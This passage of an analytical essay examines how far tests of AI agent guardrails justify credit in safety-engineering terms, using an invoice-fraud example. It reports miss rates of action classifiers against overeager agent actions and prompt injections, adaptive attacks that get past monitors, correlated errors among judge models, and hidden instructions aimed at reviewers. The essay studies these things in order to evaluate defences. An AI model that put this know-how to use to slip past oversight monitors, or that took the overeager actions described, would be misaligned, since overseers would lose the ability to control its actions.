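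By default, the software in *Scan the Skill* lets an agent take some kinds of action unattended after ten clean runs. That is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that fails a quarter of the time still has a better than 5% chance of passing ten runs in a row. *Scan the Skill* itself argues that this default is 3 to 15 times too permissive.

Each miss considerably increases the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates software trained by trial and error, calculates that showing a failure rate below 1 in 20 with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. For the invoice agent's target of 1 in 365 at 95% confidence, one miss raises the requirement from 1,092 trials to about 1,730, and two raise it to about 2,300. The company has to fix the number of trials in advance, because it can't claim 95% confidence if it keeps testing until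 the result looks good.

Trials provide little information about very rare failures. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts meant to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. If the two rates are considered equally likely beforehand, the higher rate still has a probability of about 44% after a test with no harmful responses. More discriminating tests are much more informative. If a weak system fails a test 90% of the time and a strong one fails it 10% of the time, a single pass provides as much information as passing about 4,400 of the ordinary prompts. But such a test only helps distinguish weak systems from strong ones, and does not measure how often either will fail in use.

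### Published miss rates

*SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) reported an early result for a guardrail that extracts rules from policy documents and uses language models to check an agent's actions against them. The test set contained 3,110 recordings, from six web environments, of agents that attacks had caused to break a policy. ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the broken rules and raised false alarms in 4.8% of safe cases. The share of unsafe actions it caught could differ, because a guardrail can miss one of two broken rules and still block the action. Results were weaker when ShieldAgent guarded a live agent. Among the tasks that the agent completed, the share that complied with policy ranged from 51% on GitLab, a code hosting site, to 81% on a maps site. Without a guardrail, the figures were 23% and 68%.

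For auto mode, Anthropic used three sets of data in its first published evaluation, from March 2026:

- 52 real "overeager" actions, which employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The classifier missed 17%.
- 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. It missed 5.7%.
- 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees. It wrongly blocked 0.4%.

The classifier has two stages, and the second reconsiders whatever the first flags. On its own, the first stage missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. By adding the second stage, Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions. A miss rate is therefore partly a design choice, and a supplier who quotes it without the false alarm rate gives an incomplete result.

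*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, and the classifier wrongly flagged 31.9% of the acceptable actions it reviewed.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds results from August. Auto mode blocked 89% of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

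OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that it caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections. It refused 0.9% of real requests that users had approved.

Jing and colleagues tested how well eight guardrail configurations judged whether an agent had permission for an action. Two made no mistakes on 160 written scenarios, half of which involved forbidden actions. A third, which checks for a fixed list of harmful content and not for permission, let through 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. On a harder set of formal access requests, the best model approved 1 of 448 forbidden requests and refused 10 of 767 permitted ones.

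The last column of the table below shows which SIL band each miss rate would fall into if the rate stayed the same in use, on the scale for functions that are rarely needed. It does not cover the requirements that a SIL places on development.

| Guardrail | Test | Missed | False alarms | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent, 2025 | Broken rules in recorded web tasks | 9.9% | 4.8% | SIL 1, barely |
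| Auto mode, March 2026 | Real overeager actions | 17% | 0.4% | None |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | Synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | 0.4% | SIL 1 |
| Auto mode, April 2026 | Ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 31.9% | None |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% | – | None |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Apollo's synthetic attacks | 7% | – | SIL 1 |
| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | 0.9% | SIL 1, barely |
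| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | 0.9% | SIL 2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, October 2026 | Formal access requests | 0.2% | 1.3% | SIL 2 |

These bands are generous. If attempts came once a week, SIL 1 on the per-hour scale would allow only about one miss in 600 attempts, and none of the guardrails would meet that limit.

Sampling error weakens some of the results further. Nine misses in 52 trials are consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 28%. With an observed rate of 9.7%, showing that the true rate is below 10% would take about 26,000 trials. One wrong approval in 448 puts the upper bound on the true rate at just over 1%, which moves Qwen3.5-27B from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

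Related test cases also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If the 80 forbidden scenarios were independent, catching all of them would put an upper bound of just under 4% on a guardrail's miss rate. But Jing and colleagues wrote them as two variants of each of 40 situations. If a guardrail tends to treat both variants alike, the test amounts to about 40 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 7%.

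A broken guardrail can have a low miss rate. In one test by Jing and colleagues, a small model had to explain its verdicts in a structured format, and none of the 80 forbidden actions got through. The model had correctly refused only 22 of them. The software blocked the other 58 by default because it could not read the model's answers. Only 10 of the 80 permitted actions went ahead. When the researchers forced the model to use the right format, 71 permitted actions went ahead and still no forbidden action got through.

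Overall accuracy is no better as a measure. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards document, good accuracy is not generally enough to ensure safety. If 52 of the company's 12,000 invoices a year are fraudulent, a filter that approves everything is 99.6% accurate. False alarms also matter at this scale, because a rate of 0.4% would hold up about 48 honest invoices a year and a rate of 31.9% would hold up more than 3,800.

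### Why the rates don't carry over

A guardrail's miss rate in trials predicts its miss rate in use if the trials resemble real use, the guardrail stays the same, and nobody adapts to it. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI agents.

#### Trials that resemble real use

Auto mode's miss rate ranged from 5.7% to 81.0%, mostly because the tests posed different problems. Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. Part of the gap arose because auto mode allows edits to files in the project folder without consulting the classifier, and these edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. Of the actions the classifier did review, it still missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped.

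None of these figures measures how well a classifier would detect forged delivery notes for the invoice company. The Bureau of Indian Standards document describes how to build a test set from the hazard analysis. Developers check that the set includes every identified scenario, covers the reasonable variations of each, and has enough varied cases. They also check that the verdict is stable when an input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. For the invoice company, the scenarios might include inflated quantities, altered bank details and impersonated suppliers, with variations in language, layout and amount. If another filter normally removes the crudest frauds first, the trials should contain only frauds that would get past it.

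#### A guardrail that stays the same

Developers update classifiers and the models behind them frequently, and an update that improves average performance can still make some cases worse. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Jing and colleagues changed how a model had to report its verdicts, and in five of six runs some permitted requests began to pass while others stopped passing. Published comparisons also become outdated quickly. When Anthropic compared auto mode with Auto-review in August, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before.

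The inputs to a fixed guardrail also change over time. When suppliers adopt new invoice software or the company starts buying from another country, a filter that once worked well receives documents unlike those in its training data. The Bureau of Indian Standards document calls this drift.

#### Attackers who adapt

Trajectory Labs, an independent tester, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and no attack succeeded. If each model's 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put a 95% upper bound of 0.4% on its attack success rate. Repeated runs of the same scenario may not be independent, so a bound of about 4%, based on the 72 scenarios, is safer. The test is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because only about 0.09% of the attacks succeeded without it. At that rate, a model without auto mode would have a roughly even chance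 of resisting all 720.

The testers had also developed their attacks against an older model. Later in August, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a security researcher reported an attack that succeeded in three of five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate an overall success rate, but they show that this attack works much more often than 4% of the time.

Braband and Schäbe point out that a classifier that misjudges one case will also misjudge a whole set of similar ones, so a fraudster who gets one fake invoice past the filter can get similar ones through too. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a clean assessment cannot rule out an attacker who acts only afterwards, although continued monitoring with the power to revoke approval limits the additional harm.

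### How reliable human approval is

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier. To find out how often people approve dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured.

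Testers refused the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester faced one dangerous command, so the 1,053 trials are close to independent and the sampling error is about two percentage points.

It is less clear how well the result applies elsewhere. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than an employee would be. Anthropic also published the study to support making auto mode the default. But the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, and real users behave as if the requests were a nuisance. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests altogether. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff had told Codex to run any command beginning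 with "python" without asking, which lets it do almost anything.

People pay more attention to some requests than to others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste, but a plan is also easier to assess than a single command, and users see far fewer plans.

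#### What credit a reviewer can have

Engineers use *human reliability analysis* to estimate how often people make mistakes in a task. An analyst typically starts with an error rate for that kind of task and adjusts it for working conditions such as time pressure, training and the quality of the information on the screen. The invoice company assumed, without such an analysis, that its clerk misses one bad payment in ten.

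The testers in Anthropic's study missed 86.4%, so they reduced the risk by a factor of only about 1.16. If the clerk performed that badly, approval would be almost worthless as a credited guardrail, and the other layers would have to miss no more than 1 in about 3,150 attempts, instead of 1 in 365.

The clerk has several advantages over the testers. Only payments above €5,000 need approval, and the clerk has time to compare the invoice with the order and telephone the supplier. A factor of ten is plausible under those conditions, but the company should measure it. It could insert fake fraudulent invoices into the clerk's queue and block the payments at the bank. Catching 29 out of 29, or 45 out of 46, would support a miss rate below 1 in 10. At one fake a week, testing 29 would take about seven months.

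This test may overstate how well clerks catch real fraud, because a clerk who sees a fake every week may stay more alert than one who hasn't seen a fraud in years. The company would therefore have to keep inserting fakes after the test to keep the credit. It should also test different clerks at both quiet and busy times, because 29 catches by one experienced clerk on quiet mornings don't show how a temporary replacement would perform during the month-end rush.

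### Whether a learned guardrail can be rated

There is a serious case that no learned guardrail can be given a rating. Nobody can review what a large model has learned, which is why language models probably belong in technology class III. A model's errors may be concentrated in the inputs an attacker would try, and its next version may make different errors. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review is not a security guarantee, and that they don't expect systems like it to provide deterministic guarantees.

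But a rating does not require a deterministic guarantee, and its target can be modest. The objection is strong against a claim such as "misses 1 in 3,650 attempts by any fraudster", but much weaker against one such as "misses no more than half of the known kinds of attack, in this version, until the end of March".

#### Claiming less than the trials show

Suppose the company's injection filter misses 7% of staged attacks, but the company credits it with stopping only half of real ones. The filter's miss rate could then be about seven times higher in use than in the trials without invalidating the case. Even this modest credit would relax the payee check's target from 1 in 365 to about 1 in 183, provided that the two guardrails fail independently.

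A margin of this size covers ordinary drift and some bad luck, but not a completely different workload. An 81% miss rate, like the one Ji and colleagues found, would exceed even the 50% allowance. The company therefore has to state which attacks the credit covers and treat the filter as absent for all others.

#### Statistical guarantees

*Conformal* methods set a classifier's threshold so that its error rate has a provable bound, however the classifier works internally. Suppose the company has 364 known fraudulent invoices that it did not use for training. The classifier gives each one a suspicion score, and the company sets the threshold at the lowest of these scores, blocking every invoice that scores at least that high. If the next fraudulent invoice comes from the same source as the others, each of the 365 is equally likely to have the lowest score. The chance that the new one scores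 below all the others, and so gets through, is at most 1 in 365.

This is guaranteed to meet the target with a third of the 1,092 trials, but only on average over all the sets of 364 frauds that the company might have collected. For any one set, there is about a 37% chance that the resulting threshold misses more than 1 in 365 frauds. To be 95% confident that its own threshold meets the target, the company would still need 1,092 known frauds.

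The method also doesn't limit false alarms. If one of the 364 frauds looks almost exactly like an honest invoice, the threshold has to be low enough to catch it, and the classifier may then block thousands of honest invoices. With more examples, the company could set a higher threshold that misses a few of the collected frauds. With 1,094 frauds, it could use the third-lowest score as the threshold and still have an average miss rate of at most 3 in 1,095, or 1 in 365.

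The argument fails if the next fraud does not come from the same source as the earlier ones. Fraudsters who learn what the classifier blocks will change their invoices, and nothing in the mathematics will show that they have. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) raises the same concern about statistical certificates for AI agents that attempt dangerous tasks. The certificates hold only under assumptions that audits do not test, and the certified limits can change substantially when those assumptions change. This kind of guarantee suits accidental errors, such as an agent misreading invoices, much better than deliberate fraud.

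#### Evidence that expires

A rating for a learned guardrail should apply to one version, one threshold setting and one description of the expected attacks. If any of these changes, the guardrail is best-effort again until it passes new trials. If a supplier hosts the model and updates it without notice, the company can't tell when its evidence no longer applies, so the contract should fix the version or require warning of changes.

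Running 1,092 staged emails through a classifier is quick and cheap, but writing that many realistic and sufficiently varied emails is expensive. The company also can't reuse them indefinitely, because the filter becomes better suited to that set each time a developer corrects a miss. Apollo dealt with this by keeping a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. Auto mode's miss rate fell on both sets, so the improvement didn't come only from fixing the examples Apollo had shared.

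The company also needs an expiry date for the ratings of guardrails that have not changed. The Bureau of Indian Standards document recommends monitoring performance in operation and intervening if the assumptions behind the safety case no longer hold. The company could test the guardrails with new attacks every month and investigate each fraud that a supplier or the bank reports. Successful frauds may go unnoticed for weeks, so the company should not extend a rating just because no one has reported any.

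A good classifier seems able to achieve a miss rate between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 against stated attacks, if its version is fixed and it is retested regularly. Demonstrating a rate of 1 in 3,650 would take almost 11,000 independent trials without a miss for every new version, and would still not account for a fraudster who adapts. For a risk that large, the company would do better to lower the payment limit or require proof of delivery from someone other than the supplier.

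## When several guardrails are counted together

The invoice company's layers together must miss no more than 1 in 3,650 attempts at a €250,000 fraud, and the company is unlikely to be able to show that a learned guardrail meets that limit alone. It might instead combine several weaker guardrails and multiply their miss rates, as in layer of protection analysis. Multiplying gives the correct combined miss rate only if the guardrails fail independently.

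### When miss rates multiply

For any two guardrails:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the guardrails are independent, a miss by one does not change the chance that the other misses, so the last factor is the second guardrail's ordinary miss rate. Two independent injection filters that each miss 1 in 100 hidden commands would together miss 1 in 10,000.

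Now suppose that a tenth of each filter's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as a language that neither can read. These shared misses make up 0.001 of all attempts. Each filter also misses another 0.009 for reasons of its own, so the joint miss rate is:

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925

Almost eleven times as many commands get through as would if the filters' misses were independent. Adding a third filter with the same weakness lowers the joint miss rate only to about 1 in 999 (0.001 + 0.009³). The rate never falls below 1 in 1,000, however many similar filters the company adds. Reducing the shared weakness works better. If only a twentieth of the misses had a shared cause, two filters would jointly miss about 1 in 1,700.

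Engineers call the shared fraction the *beta factor*. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as the default model of common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508. Typical values are 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher when the components share their environment, design or maintenance.

If the company knows each filter's miss rate but not how much their misses overlap, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero to the lower of the two rates. The company can then safely claim only that the pair misses at most 1 in 100, the miss rate of the better filter.

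Guardrails can also miss the same commands without sharing a component. Suppose one hidden command in ten is hard to recognise, and each filter misses a tenth of the hard commands and none of the easy ones. Each filter still misses 1 in 100 overall. Even if their verdicts on any given hard command are independent, 1 command in 1,000 gets past both filters, rather than the 1 in 10,000 found by multiplying their overall miss rates. A fraudster who works out which commands are hard and sends only those will get past both filters 1 time in 100.

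Software engineers met this problem long before language models. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) cites a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson, which showed that independently developed programs generally do not fail independently.

The company's calculation has the same weakness. The company assumed that the clerk misses 1 bad payment in 10, regardless of what the payee check does. But a bad payment that has passed the check may look unusually convincing, perhaps because the fraudster's account is on the approved list. If the clerk misses half of the bad payments that pass the check, the joint rate is 1 in 730 when the payee check meets its target of 1 in 365. With one attempt a day, the expected loss is €125,000 a year instead of €25,000.

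### What an agent's guardrails have in common

If the agent and its judge run on the same model, text that misleads one will probably mislead the other. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, add that filters can share gaps in language coverage. If one classifier cannot read Telugu written in Latin letters, the next one probably can't either.

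The agent and the judge may both read the fraudster's email, so the same text can mislead both. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) warns that attackers can address hidden instructions to the reviewing models too. Even a judge from another developer can believe the forged invoice. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that copies of a final agent cannot correct an error that they all receive from an earlier stage. The company can reduce this overlap by giving the judge facts from the company's own records instead of the email.

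Two guardrails hosted by the same cloud provider can go offline or change together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that a different model version from the one requested answered 50 of 112 batches sent to one judge. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the substitution was a field in the log. A company with two judges at that provider could lose its evidence for both without noticing.

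Guardrails based on the same written policy can share its omissions. If the policy does not require a phone call when a supplier's bank details change, the coded rules and the judge's instructions will probably not require one either.

An injection filter may send suspicious emails to the same clerk who approves large payments, so both protections weaken when that clerk is tired or busy. The company can also count the clerk twice by mistake. One of Yang's judges asked for human review of 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those requests counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not. A company that uses the 1.4% figure has already counted the reviewer, so it can't count the same person again as a separate layer.

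### How far the misses of models overlap

Yang's study is the most direct measurement for AI agents. It compared a set of 174 text-matching rules with four language models acting as judges, using the 560 actions that a guardrail should have blocked.

| Pair | Missed alone | Both miss, if independent | Both actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
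| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second judge missed about half of the actions that the first had missed, whereas an independent judge would have missed about a tenth of them.

Yang also calculates how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate. When requests for human review count as misses, two judges are equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and all four together are equivalent to only 1.65. The rules and one judge are equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different developers brought no clear advantage.

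Improving one guardrail can also leave the combination no more effective. An additional set of cloud-security rules reduced the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but any three of the judges already caught everything the new rules caught.

The good result for rules and a judge does not establish that they are independent, because it depends on seven cases that both missed. The true rate of joint misses could be as high as 2.6%, nearly twice the predicted rate. The test also included no attacks adapted to the guardrails. In an unfamiliar set about cloud systems, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions, and a layer that weak adds little even if it is independent. On risky commands collected by another team, every layer missed most cases, and the overlap between rules and judges was about midway between none and complete.

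Language models also make similar mistakes to one another in other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three developers' models had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Those models are now old, but newer models' errors may overlap at least as much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

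Symbolic guardrails have the same problem if a model writes their code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Campos (2026) had models write several versions of the same programs. Groups of three and five versions achieved 43% and 44% of the reliability gain expected from independent failures, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. Having one coding model write the payee check twice would therefore be a poor substitute for proving the check correct. Part of a large gain can still be worth having, though, and according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), correlated failures do not by themselves make redundancy useless.

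### Panels and votes

He and Yu tried to make reviewers make different mistakes. They used panels of two to seven AI reviewers to assess proposed changes to cloud systems. The reviewers ran on different models, had different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and could see different records. Some roles could veto a change.

On synthetic test cases, a single agent reviewing its own proposal approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, a panel of copies of one model approved 21.0%, and a diverse panel approved 0.3%. The diverse panel may have done better partly because it could draw on more capable models, while the copies all ran on a compact one. Roles also seem to matter, since panels whose members had generic roles approved 14.8%. In a simulation where the reviewers' failures were completely correlated, the diverse panel's approval rate rose to 8.4%.

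This looks inconsistent with Yang's finding that judges from different developers overlap heavily. One likely explanation is that Yang's judges all had the same task and saw the same information. Giving guardrails different tasks and information may reduce overlap more than choosing them from different developers.

The rule for combining verdicts matters as well. If any one of three independent filters can block an action, and each misses 1 bad action in 100, about 1 in a million gets through. If blocking takes a majority, two misses are enough to let a bad action through, and about 1 in 3,400 does. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read chemical hazard statements and take a majority vote. On substances with several hazards, the best model made no errors in 70 runs and the vote made one. The difference is too small to show that voting increased errors, but adding the two weaker models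 brought no visible benefit.

The software that combines the verdicts can also fail. If its errors let 1 bad action in 1,000 through, adding reviewers cannot reduce the overall miss rate below that.

Letting each filter block invoices on its own increases false alarms. Three filters that each wrongly stop 1% of honest invoices could together stop up to 3%, or 360 of the company's 12,000 invoices a year.

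### The case for three certified layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* argues that no single guardrail can make an agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. In its example of a care robot, the first layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the care home's policies. Once the robot can sense its surroundings, the second layer checks whether conditions allow the plan, for example whether a room is closed for a medical procedure. The third checks the robot's movements as they happen. The paper concludes that an agent needs all three layers, each with its own certification.

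The paper's illustrative success rates for these layers are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. Each layer guards against a different kind of failure, so the robot is safe only if all three succeed. The table compares these layers with three redundant ones that have the same success rates but all guard against the same failure, so harm occurs only if all three fail.

| What is known about overlap | Different failures: chance that the robot is safe | Same failure: chance that all three miss |
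|---|---|---|
| The layers are independent | 78.7% | 1 in 2,500 |
| Nothing | 77% to 90% | Zero to 1 in 20 |

Independence makes a very large difference for redundant layers but little for the care robot, and at least one of the robot's tasks in ten goes wrong under any assumption. Multiplying the robot's three miss rates would give a failure rate of 1 in 2,500, but the correct figure under independence is about 1 in 5.

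The result improves if earlier layers remove plans that later layers would handle badly. The paper assumes success rates of 0.94 and 0.96 for the later layers on the plans that reach them, which gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 85.7%.

The paper wrongly presents one of its formulas as giving a minimum for the chance that the robot is safe, when it gives a maximum. The formula uses the rate at which pairs of layers fail together. In the paper's example, that rate is 2% and the formula gives 83.0%, but the exact figure is 82.6%. All three layers cannot fail together more often than two of them do, so the correct minimum is 81%.

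The argument for exactly three layers depends on three premises:

- A layer must approve the plan before execution, using only information available before the agent observes the world.
- A layer must check the surroundings against actual observations.
- A layer can check movements only while they are happening.

The premise about approving the plan is stronger than its justification supports. The paper defends it on the grounds that physical actions often cannot be undone, but that only requires a check before the irreversible action and doesn't limit what the agent observes beforehand. The invoice company's payee check runs after the agent has read the email and before any money moves, and it can apply the policy and look up the current list in one step. If the premise requires only a check of this kind, the first two layers can merge. The premise about movement has no obvious counterpart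 for an agent that pays with a single tool call.

The narrower conclusion that a guardrail cannot verify facts unavailable when it runs still holds for the invoice agent. It assumes only that information arrives over time. The paper accepts that one component could make all three checks in sequence, but classifies it as three layers with hidden boundaries, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a layer. Certifying the layers separately does help an auditor find which check has weakened. The company should still test the whole combination, as Yang recommends, because separate tests do not show how often the layers miss the same cases.

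### How much credit a layer may have

In layer of protection analysis, a protective layer earns credit only if it is independent, effective and auditable.

A layer is *independent* if neither the initiating event nor the failure of another credited layer disables it. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) gives an example from ATLAS, a particle detector at CERN, where a dedicated safety system can put equipment into a safe state without relying on the routine control system. For the invoice agent, a clerk who calls the supplier on a number from the company's own records is much more independent than one who rereads the email.

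*Effective* means the layer can prevent the specific hazardous event in time. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this with assumed detection rates. A filter on the user's input hardly affects instructions hidden in documents that the system retrieves later, so it reduces successful attacks only from 80% to 76%. An output filter brings the rate down to 42%. Having a separate model without permissions read the documents reduces it to 4.2%.

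A layer is *auditable* if people can check through tests and records that it works. Guardrails often run in sequence, and the log may record only the first one that refused. To measure overlap, the company has to run every guardrail on the same test cases, including those that another guardrail has already refused.

IEC 61511 also limits an analyst to claiming a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for a protective layer in an ordinary control system that does not conform to the standard, as in Chambers's fuel terminal example. The analyst may count at most two such layers for one sequence of events, or one if the control system itself caused the problem. These limits let a plant benefit from ordinary equipment without basing a large safety claim on it.

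A cap of 10 would have been too high for three of the nine published results on learned guardrails discussed earlier. A cap of 2 would have been too high for only one of them, but also for the paid testers, who approved 86% of dangerous commands.

A company could reasonably start with these limits for guardrails that it has not rated itself:

| Guardrail | Largest risk reduction factor |
|---|---|
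| All learned guardrails together | 2 |
| A symbolic guardrail with an exact rule, after testers have tried to bypass it | 10 |
| Human approval, before anyone has measured it | 1, which means no credit |

These numbers are a matter of judgement. The learned guardrails share one credit because two filters that each stop half the attacks may stop the same half. Text-matching rules meant to recognise danger should share that credit too, since Yang's rules missed more than half of the unfamiliar cases. The credits are based on other people's tests, so the company should withdraw them if its own results are worse.

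With these caps, the invoice company could claim a total factor of at most 20 for its unrated guardrails, provided that the payee check fails independently of the learned guardrails. That is too low for €250,000 payments, which require a factor of 3,650, and also for the original €20,000 limit. At the original limit, 2.6 of the 52 attempts a year would succeed, and the company would lose €52,000 against a tolerance of €25,000. If the learned guardrails keep their factor of 2, the company needs evidence that the payee check misses no more than 1 in 21 attempts at the lower limit, or 1 in 1,825 at the higher one.

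## How developers grade guardrails today

Frontier model developers publish a great deal about their safeguards, but they mostly judge them as a set and state the result in words. An organisation that deploys an agent needs separate evidence for each guardrail it credits. Two proposals from autumn 2026 offer ways to grade that evidence.

### Anthropic's case for its weapons filters

Anthropic runs classifiers on its strongest models to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. These classifiers are learned guardrails, although they guard against people misusing an answer rather than against a wrongful tool call. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains why the company considered its safeguards good enough.

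Anthropic required itself to identify the most likely paths to harm and put "significant obstacles" in them. It set no numerical target, arguing that nobody can yet quantify the risk of AI-assisted weapons using solid real-world statistics. It explicitly rejected a stricter reading of its policy, under which the safeguards would have to be 100% effective or cover unlikely paths too.

The main evidence was how much effort attackers needed. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. It cared most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole subject, because it expected someone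 trying to make a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic warned that the classifiers in its products might be easier to beat because they were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

Attacker effort is a useful measure when attackers weigh costs against gains. Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, based on 50 hours' work at $520 an hour. If a fraudster had to spend that much to get one email past the invoice company's filter, a single €20,000 payment would hardly cover the cost, but a €250,000 payment easily would. The fraudster could also reuse the trick on other companies, and once someone publishes it, other attackers can use it for free. Anthropic therefore combined the classifiers with slower monitoring, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, black-market monitoring, and repairs that often take 1 to 10 days, and its conclusion was about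 the whole combination.

An estimate in human hours also goes out of date as attackers automate. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic says its automated system, tested on eight bounty questions and three generations of classifiers, matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations, and took 24 to 48 hours where the bounties had run for weeks or months. If an attacker had similar tools, "50 hours of skilled work" would be a much weaker assurance than it was in 2025.

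### Who decides that the safeguards suffice

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, matched levels of protection to levels of capability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protection in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives as the reason that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protection.

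The current policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment. It does set a minimum standard for one guardrail, requiring its weapons classifiers to remain at least as robust as the first version. This keeps the classifiers from becoming less robust than that version, but it doesn't establish whether the first version was good enough.

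Developers also report the results in words rather than numbers. The headings in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describe some harms as "likely to be mitigated" and others as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers can rank these phrases, but they can't use them in a calculation or check them against a tolerable loss.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve if the case depends heavily on comparisons with other developers' models. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and the report's public version omits important information. The Trust can request a review at other times, but the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not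 done so for the August report.

Outsiders can still test a conclusion stated in words rather than numbers. In February 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR could judge the argument without a numerical target because Anthropic had set out its reasoning, but METR's conclusion does not bind the company.

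An overall judgement can also hide a gap in one guardrail. Anthropic disclosed in August that its biological weapons filters had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of conversations at 133 million. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company then revised its earlier assessment of the weapons risk for the worse. A separate record for each filter, listing the traffic it must cover and when each route was last tested, would have given staff a better chance of noticing the gap sooner.

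In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it becomes better at flagging misuse, as its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He also delayed the training of the next model by six weeks and said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The company held back its main product because of the quality of a guardrail, but neither "better" nor "satisfied" specifies a target, and the company itself decides when it has made enough progress.

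### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

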